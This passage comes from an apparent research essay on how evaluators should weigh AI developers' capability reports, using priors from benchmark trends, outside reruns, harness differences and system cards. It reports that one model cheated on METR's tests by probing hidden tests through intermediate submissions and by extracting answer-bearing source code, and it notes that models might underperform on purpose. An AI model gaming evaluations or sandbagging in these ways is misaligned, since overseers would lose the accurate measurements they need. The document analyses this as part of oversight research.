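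The evaluator's prior matters a good deal when she doesn't know N. Suppose the laboratory publishes 33 hours, and she thinks it equally likely that this was the only run or the best of ten. If her prior is peaked around 20 hours, a result of 33 is surprising either way, but it is about four times as likely under best-of-ten selection as from a single run, so she should put the probability of selection at about 81%.

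Under an improper flat prior, the figure provides no evidence about the number of runs. It would be a typical single result if the true length were 33 hours and a typical best of ten if it were about 30, and she has no reason to find either length more plausible, so her odds between one run and ten stay even. Her best estimate is 31.5 hours, halfway between the corrected and uncorrected figures. That estimate depends entirely on what she assumed about N beforehand, so if she had no idea how many runs the laboratory might have done, she couldn't say how much to subtract.

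She could learn about N from other evidence, such as the spread of several published runs or the cost of each test. If the laboratory had to report every run, she would know N directly.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

Unravelling requires receivers to judge a missing report fairly harshly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do so in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and those who withheld information were largely acting on these predictions.

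*Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) reports an experiment based on this game with 303 participants at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and either revealed it truthfully to two receivers or said nothing. Each receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more reveals the number, and receivers guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

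In one treatment, the two receivers could discuss their guesses in an online chat for up to a minute. In another, the instructions described the number as a restaurant's hygiene rating, which the restaurant's owner could choose to display. Between rounds, nobody received feedback on their choices.

| | Baseline | Chat | Hygiene ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders revealing a 1 | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Senders revealing a 2 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
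| Senders revealing a 3 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| Senders revealing a 4 | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Senders revealing a 5 | 90% | 87% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

Receivers were only partly naive about silence. One who thought that silence meant nothing would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. In each treatment, receivers' guesses moved roughly 70% of the way from 3 to the average number that senders were hiding. The remaining gap was statistically significant in all three treatments, but the gap in the chat treatment was no longer significant when Montero and Sheth adjusted for the numbers drawn not being perfectly uniform.

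Neither treatment changed the guesses significantly from the baseline. Most pairs of receivers used the chat at least once, but they used it in only 44% of rounds. Receivers who scored higher on a short reasoning test guessed slightly lower after silence.

Montero and Sheth also found that senders with middling numbers often stayed silent when revealing would have earned them more. In the baseline, 37% of senders with a 3 did so. Revealing a 3 earned about 57 points if the receivers reported it correctly, while the guesses after silence, which averaged 2.26, would earn at most 28. Hiding a 2 could earn more than revealing it, because that average was above 2. Naive receivers therefore explain only part of the missing disclosure.

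These experiments used a small range with a known worst value, and the receivers knew that the sender had a number. An evaluator without those advantages would find it harder to know what to infer from silence. If she has few earlier reports to compare with later outcomes, she may also get little of the feedback that Jin and colleagues found to matter.

Outside the laboratory, firms can have further reasons to withhold even good results. Montero and Sheth cite research on firms that withhold favourable information today to avoid having to disclose again later, when the news may be worse. An evaluator who always assumed the worst would underestimate such a firm.

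## What an evaluator of a new AI system knows before reading the report

So far we have chosen the evaluator's prior to suit the argument. A regulator reading a developer's report on a real AI system already has her own prior, and it is flatter for some numbers in the report than for others.

As in the running example, the state is the system's true capability, the signal is what the developer found in its internal tests, and ability is the quality of those tests. The signal can be poor even at a careful company. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers don't know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. The test tasks have to be good stand-ins for the capability that matters, and the testers have to draw out everything the system can do. If they miss some of it, the signal is too low, which produces the lopsided errors discussed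 earlier. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system might underperform on purpose, in which case the developer would itself be receiving an unreliable report from its system.

### Earlier systems, trends and forecasts

An evaluator almost always has some baseline for a new system's general capability, because the system has hundreds of predecessors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines their test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

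The index assumes that a model of capability C gets an average score of

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where the slope α measures how sharply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation starts from a wide, flat prior on every model's capability and makes no use of release dates. An index score is therefore close to a raw signal, and an evaluator can average it with a trend over time without counting the trend twice.

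The trend is fairly regular. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024 and finds a rise of about 15 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, used such series to make simple forecasts of future capabilities.

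METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a measure close to the task length in the running example. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better known than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

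Expert forecasts are a weaker source. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting capabilities, and critics have since accused forecasters of both underestimating and overestimating AI. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate of about 2 for Anthropic. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

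### A prior from a trend line

Suppose a developer announces on 3 September 2026 that its new system has the highest score yet on the index. Epoch's line, fitted to the 13 reasoning models that held the record when they came out, reaches 165.3 on that date. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record holder runs from 162.0 to 170.8, which allows for both error in the line and the scatter of individual models around it.

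A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. If we ignore that this interval is a little lopsided, its width of 8.8 points gives a standard deviation of 2.7, so the prior has

μ = 165.3 and ν = 1/2.7² = 0.14.

The reported score has an error too. Epoch's own 90% intervals for the leading systems of summer 2026 are about 6 points wide, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 and a precision τ of 0.31. If the developer measures the score with the same precision and reports it honestly, the evaluator should weight the report by 0.31/(0.31 + 0.14), or 69%, and the trend by the remaining 31%.

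| Reported score | Best estimate | Discount in points | Discount in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 166.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 170 | 168.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 175 | 172.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 180 | 175.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on that date, and Epoch's September 2026 page on the system gives it 167 points. Epoch had fitted the trend line before it had a score for Astra, so this was a fair test of the trend. An evaluator would hardly have needed to discount a report of 167.

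A report of 175 would be much harder to accept, because an honest measurement would land that far above the trend line only about once in 700 times. The evaluator should then ask whether the developer picked its best run or inflated the figure, or whether the trend has broken, rather than simply averaging. A developer that shares this prior and wants only to look accurate would also be tempted to subtract the 3-point discount from its measurement before reporting it.

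The proper discount may be larger than the one in the table, because Epoch's interval is for the score that Epoch will calculate, which already contains measurement error. Without that error, the standard deviation for the capability itself is about 2.0, and the best estimate after a report of 175 falls to 170.7.

The prior is wider for a system that sets no record. The 12 models in Epoch's data released in July 2026 scored between 145.2 and 161.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9. An evaluator who knew only that a system came out that month should give an equally precise report 88% of the weight. She would usually know more, such as who built the system and what that company's last model scored.

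An evaluator who uses a prior of this kind can also penalise an honest developer when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI reports that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration that October. In mid-December 2024, Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning was at 134.3, and the upper end of its 90% interval was 139.2. OpenAI's o1, released that week, scores 142.7. An evaluator who relied on the older trend and assumed the same measurement error as before would have lowered an honest report of 142.7 to 140.5.

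### Results beyond the reach of the tests

A trend is useful only while somebody can still measure new systems on the same scale. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Estimates below that level were already imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

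The next month METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same test software. In some tasks, it exploited its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
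|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

At a doubling time of 131 days, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 20 months of progress. The interval in the middle row covers about three and a half years of progress. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

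Although its own test failed, METR concluded that the system's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied instead on a prior, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the sender, had shared.

Past measurements can change too. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Hours are also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a prior that is flat in the logarithm of hours assigns both ranges the same probability because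 each is a tenfold increase.

METR has since extended its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update published in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks should make the trend usable further up the scale, but open-ended tasks need human judges, so the results will depend partly on who the judges are.

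Ordinary benchmarks also saturate, typically within one to three years according to Epoch AI. In Epoch's formula, the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a system that improves from 145 to 150 points on the index should raise its score from 48% to 72%. An improvement from 165 to 170, also about four months of progress, should raise it only from 98.4% to 99.4%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

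OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and describes such results as the most these tests can measure. As noted earlier, an evaluator with an improper prior can't get an estimate from a perfect score, while one who trusts the trend will believe roughly what she believed before.

Faulty questions also make past scores less useful for comparison. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports the results of Epoch's own review of that benchmark. Scores on the old version are a doubtful baseline for scores on the corrected one, and Epoch treats the two as separate benchmarks in its index.

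### Skills without a track record

Even when a benchmark is new and top scores are far below the maximum, an evaluator may have little basis for predicting a new system's score. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns its way around unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. On 3 September, less than six months later, the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up, and a different set-up gave a higher score. An evaluator with a prior peaked around the March result would have taken an honest report of 62.7% for a mistake or fraud.

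Yet Astra's score on Epoch's index was less than 2 points above the trend line. An average over dozens of benchmarks can rise smoothly while the score on one of them jumps, so an evaluator can have a good prior for general capability and almost none for a particular skill. A regulator worried about a single dangerous skill therefore knows less before reading the report than someone evaluating general capability.

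A model can likewise score well on benchmarks without being useful in practice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. METR's November update describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

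Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing. He finds that the length of real tasks on which OpenAI's systems succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, an evaluator who bases her prior about real work on a benchmark trend will expect too much and scrutinize an inflated report too little. But his evidence comes from the developers, so she can't use it as an independent check on them.

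### How much AI speeds up AI research

Outsiders have the least to compare a laboratory's report with when it covers how much AI is speeding up the laboratory's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders find it hard to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens within the leading laboratories.

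Until recently, the figures came almost entirely from the laboratories. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

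The estimate depends on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

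These factors apply to the overall pace of improvement. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and called that judgement substantially uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

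An evaluator now has some reason to doubt a report that AI has sped up another laboratory's progress tenfold, since METR's range for Anthropic ends near threefold. But that range comes from one company in one period, and readers can't check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

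Uncertainty about the pace of research also weakens the trend-based prior for general capability. Suppose an evaluator looking a year ahead thinks progress is equally likely to be 14 points a year or 1.4 times that rate. Even if individual models scatter around the trend no more than before, the standard deviation of her prior rises from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and the weight she should give a report of the same precision rises from 69% to 82%.

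### What the developer already knows

An evaluator thus has a usable prior for the general index score that a record-setting system will get a few months ahead. Her prior is rougher for other systems and for time horizons of up to about 16 hours. It is nearly flat for much longer tasks, for a skill that only a new benchmark measures, and for the effect of AI on a laboratory's research. She has some information about each of these last three, but so little that an honest and precise report would almost entirely determine what she believes.

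The developer rarely shares this ignorance. It has tested earlier versions and watched the system improve during training, and it may have stronger models that it hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed the training runs of three unreleased models between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic could see that part of its trend line before outsiders could. This is the one-sided case described earlier, in which the evaluator's flat prior does little to make the sender report honestly.

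According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close to 2 the company's estimate was.

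## How developers' reports compare with outside checks

In its risk report, Anthropic published something vaguer than its private estimate. A company might do this because it wants to seem less capable, or merely because it is cautious. How much checking a report needs depends partly on what the developer wants readers to believe.

### What developers want readers to believe

As in the running example, a developer's directional motive depends on its audience. It wants customers and investors to expect high capability, but it wants a regulator to expect low scores on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge where a high score could force it to add safeguards or delay a release.

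Both pressures can act on the same skill, since hacking ability attracts companies that defend networks and worries regulators who think about attackers. A public document reaches both audiences. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic claims that the model ranks first on tests of coding and knowledge work but remains behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. The admission did Anthropic little harm, because Mythos 5 is also its own model, and may have reassured regulators.

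Developers also want a reputation for careful measurement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it supported its claim about the model's coding ability with an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that does its own testing of models. OpenAI reported a score of 80, 2.8 points above Anthropic's Fable 5. Readers can look that number up, so it is closer to verifiable information than to cheap talk.

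Claims of low dangerous capability probably need the most checking. In the earlier model of a sender with an unknown motive, the evaluator's error grows as the sender has less to lose by lying. Reporting a false score on a public benchmark is risky because anyone with access to the system can rerun the test. Far fewer people can test a system's knowledge of weapons with its safeguards switched off. A regulator who has no trend data for that skill will rely heavily on what the developer reports.

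A developer that wants a high score has a strong reason to test thoroughly, because it needs to find the best its system can do. One that wants a low score can stop testing early and report the result accurately, since the measured score will already be low.

### Scores that others could reproduce

The most direct check for false figures is to run the same test again. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's. For example, OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch's by 2.8 points, the most of any model tested.

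Developers reported seven of the eight figures. Mistral had published none, so Epoch used an outside figure that the company endorsed. Six of the seven developer-reported figures were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each figure were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that developers' figures tend to be slightly higher.

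Epoch's significance test would probably have missed a bias of that size. It allows an error of 2 to 3.2 points for each model, roughly the error expected from drawing 198 questions at random. But Epoch and the developers asked the same questions, so the choice of questions affects both scores alike and can't explain much of the gap between them. A developer could have added 3 points without failing the test. The comparison rules out large inflation, but only on this one benchmark.

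Older figures agreed less well. Anthropic reported 65% on the same questions for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or sampling settings they used.

A published score can also be wrong without anyone lying. The Decoder, a news site, reports that IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The test environment apparently contained each project's full version history, including changes made after the bug was reported, and the model read the existing fixes there. An outside developer found the fault only after the score had attracted much attention. The model's own developer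 may have honestly reported a bad signal.

None of these comparisons revealed an invented number. The theory predicts roughly this for a public test that others can repeat, even when the developer wants to seem more capable than it is.

### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Most of the large gaps come from differences in test conditions. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both that score and the 62.7% mentioned earlier for the same model on the same private set of games.

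The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

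| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's features and no reasoning, Astra beat its own best standard score by 34 points. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

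The right score depends on the evaluator's question. A regulator who wants to know what people can do with Astra should use the higher one, because OpenAI's customers can use OpenAI's features. Someone comparing companies needs the same harness for all of them, which is why ARC Prize uses the standard one. In the reporting game, the two scores would be accurate signals of different states.

Readers went wrong when they compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so about 40% of the apparent jump came from changing the harness.

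A quotation on OpenAI's launch page lacks a similar detail. In it, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He doesn't mention there that Astra did this with the provider's features, which ARC Prize reports on its own page. The foundation has since decided to publish labeled results from both harnesses. It does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

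### Terminal-Bench and the choice of agent

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The model works through an agent, a program that gives it tools and instructions. Several parties have published scores for the same models, so we can compare the scores a company reports for its own system with those reported by others.

R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures, including those for rival models, alongside Anthropic's figures for its own models. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists results for the companies' own agents and for Terminus 2, a neutral agent made by the benchmark's developers. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports an independent result for GPT-5.6 Sol using Terminus 2.

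| Model | Its developer's figure | OpenAI's figure for a rival | Leaderboard, developer's agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | – | – | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | – | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | 78.9% | – |

The developer's own figure is the highest in every row. The excess ranges from 0.9 points to nearly 10, and each task is worth 1.1 points.

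OpenAI seems to have treated its rival fairly, since its figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are within 0.3 points of the leaderboard's. But its figure for GPT-5.5 is 4.6 points above the leaderboard's result for that model with OpenAI's own agent. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 4.6 points. On the leaderboard, it leads by 0.3 points when each model uses its own company's agent and trails by 2.2 when both use Terminus 2. Each leaderboard score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so one can conclude only that the two models are close.

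The choice of agent explains at least part of this. Anthropic got its figures using an agent called mini-SWE-agent, which neither company's leaderboard entry uses. Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified that switching agents changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and concluded that the choice of agent had the biggest effect on overall performance. A developer that tries several agents and publishes the best result is reporting what its system can do with good tools. It should then search just as carefully for the best agent for its rival's system, but it has little reason to.

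Vals AI no longer runs this benchmark on new models because Terminal-Bench 4.0 has replaced it, so outside comparisons have lapsed. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top scorer on the new version's 66 harder tasks, at 67.2%. Version 4.1 has the same tasks but updated scoring programs, so an evaluator has to check the version number before comparing scores.

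### When the outside check measures something else

In an early case of an outside check made after the system had changed, Epoch AI tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025 and got a lower score than OpenAI had announced. In a report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger agent or more computing time. The problems may also have differed, since one version of the benchmark had 180 and a later one had 290.

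ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, then pointed out that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou likewise said that the production version was better suited to real-world use and faster than the one in the demonstration. ARC Prize relabelled its old results as "preview" results. The tested model had scored 75.7% at about $200 per task and 87.5% at about $34,400 per task, which is about 172 times the cost.

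If these explanations are right, OpenAI's original figure was an honest report on a system that customers could not buy. The reputational model assumes that the evaluator later observes the same state the sender reported on, but here she observed a different one.

Differences of this kind weaken the penalty for careless reporting. The surveyor in the earlier example was equally likely to be precise or careless. When the evaluator learned the exact truth, an error of 3 degrees cut his chance of being precise to 6%. If her own check instead has an error of 5 degrees, she can't tell his mistakes from hers. A gap of 3 degrees between his report and her check then raises the chance slightly, to 54%, and a gap of 10 degrees lowers it only to 38%.

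With AI benchmarks, an evaluator's own errors can easily be this large, and they tend to lower the score. Epoch tested several open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned errors or cut-off answers, which lowered the scores. The hosts did noticeably worse with newer models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scores 23 percentage points higher on a customer-service benchmark through its own interface than through the standard one.

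A developer that expects outside tests to underrate its new model has a reason to report a lower score than it measured, since it could otherwise seem to have exaggerated when the outside results come in. Judging by the published scores, few developers have done this, perhaps because they value a high score on launch day more than agreement with an outside test some weeks later.

Even so, an outside score lower than the developer's is weak evidence of dishonesty until someone has run both test set-ups on the same system, as ARC Prize did.

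### Selected and missing results

Selection is harder to detect than a favourable set-up because it happens before publication. The few cases where its extent is known are fairly mild. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%. Readers can calculate this worst case because they know how many problems are missing.

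Astra's 99.9% is the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort, 1.6 points above their average of 98.3%. Again, readers know this only because ARC Prize published all six. Neither case shows how many agents, prompts or model versions developers usually try before choosing the figure for a launch post.

Most published results have no score from another party to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark combinations, 98.2% had a score from only one party.

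Outsiders often report benchmark results. According to Reuel and colleagues, results that only the developer has reported are most common for agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks with tools (15.1%), and for general ones (12.5%). They are rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). These figures cover benchmark scores, not a developer's overall judgement that its system poses little risk, so they don't necessarily contradict the argument that claims of low danger most need checking.

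The collection contains 181 groups of scores in which different organisations reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues do not state whether developers' scores were higher. Their threshold also ignores chance, which matters on a benchmark with fewer than a hundred tasks. Across all the combinations that more than one party had reported, the rate was much lower, at 7.2%, so the share of conflicting scores depends heavily on which scores count as comparable.

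Readers usually lack the details to find out why two scores differ. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is missing from 93.9% of the results. For the 180 combinations with published scores from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers reported none. An evaluator who finds a gap of 5 points therefore can't easily tell whether it reflects a better agent or a lucky run, and the developer can offer either explanation without penalty.

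Developers omit safety information more often than technical information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model. More than 90% of the cards covered the technical categories, while fewer than half covered many of the safety-critical ones.

The earlier model of a laboratory that may have no result can help a reader interpret gaps in developers' reports. With a uniform prior, if half of all laboratories were silent, half of the silent ones would be hiding something and the rest would have nothing to publish. This is only a rough guide, because real developers have other reasons for silence, including secrecy and haste. But it suggests that she should lower her opinion of a silent developer without assuming the worst.

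### Danger before and after safeguards

A developer can test an AI system for a dangerous skill before or after adding mitigations, such as training the system to refuse harmful requests or filtering its answers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish both results so that policymakers can make informed decisions.

Suppose a system without safeguards completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its safeguards block 19 attempts out of 20. With the safeguards on, it scores 3%. An incapable system might also score 3%, and readers who saw only that score couldn't tell the two apart until somebody found a way past the safeguards. If a company published only the 60%, readers would overestimate what an ordinary user could do.

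Both figures are accurate, and a developer that wants to seem harmless will prefer the lower one. The evaluator can't work back from 3% to 60% unless she knows how strong the safeguards are, and she probably has no trend line for that. Public documents often omit the higher figure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which grades companies on safety, lists assessing risks on models before mitigation among the practices that distinguished OpenAI from its competitors.

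### How far outsiders have confirmed system cards

Developers present most of their safety claims in system cards, which accompany new models and can run to hundreds of pages. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was still much worse at AI research than the company's human engineers and was improving along the expected trend. It reported that METR's testing was consistent with this conclusion. The card for Anthropic's next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, contains similar statements about the models' abilities and METR's testing.

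This is real outside support, though "consistent with" is a modest standard. When METR's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied on the general trend and on scores from OpenAI. If its work for Anthropic relied on similar evidence, its agreement would add less than an independent measurement. The claim is also hard to disprove. In the later card, Anthropic describes the effect on its research as in line with current trends, but METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled from its 2024 and 2025 level. The statement could be true even if a reader who took "current trends" to mean the older pace would have been badly misled.

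Other outsiders can only read the card and argue with it. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July card for Opus 5, thezvi rejects a finding of limited capability on the grounds that Anthropic got too little out of the model. In a 24-hour study that cost $10,000, the model sat idle for eight hours. A sensible user, thezvi objects, would have stepped in and tried again, and what matters is what such a user could get the model to do. One would expect this error from a developer with a reason to want a low result, although an honest developer in a hurry could make it too.

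thezvi could make this objection because Anthropic had described how the study went wrong. Of OpenAI's much shorter card for another model, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that it seems "stingy" next to Anthropic's. Only months earlier, *AI Transparency Atlas* had found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections of the five developers it compared, so a company's openness can vary from one release to the next. A developer that publishes the details of a failed experiment gives critics something to attack. One that leaves them out gets a complaint about length, which is probably easier to live with.

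Developers sometimes revise their safety claims against their own interest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a system acts against its developer's intentions). In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low". It said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

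A company that wants to seem safe gains little from changing its assessment in this way, so the new assessment is easier to believe than the old one. Anthropic says a series of incidents prompted the change. The July assessment of Opus 5 had also relied partly on the earlier assessment of Fable 5, because Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. If the company had underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it would have underestimated the risk from Opus 5 as well.

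## Ways to make reports reliable without a baseline

An evaluator with no earlier systems to compare a report with can still change what the sender gains by misreporting. She can commit to a scoring rule, which helps when the sender wants to look accurate. She can audit, which helps when the sender wants to push her estimate up or down. If nobody will ever observe the state, she can compare the reports of several informed parties.

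### Scoring the report by its error

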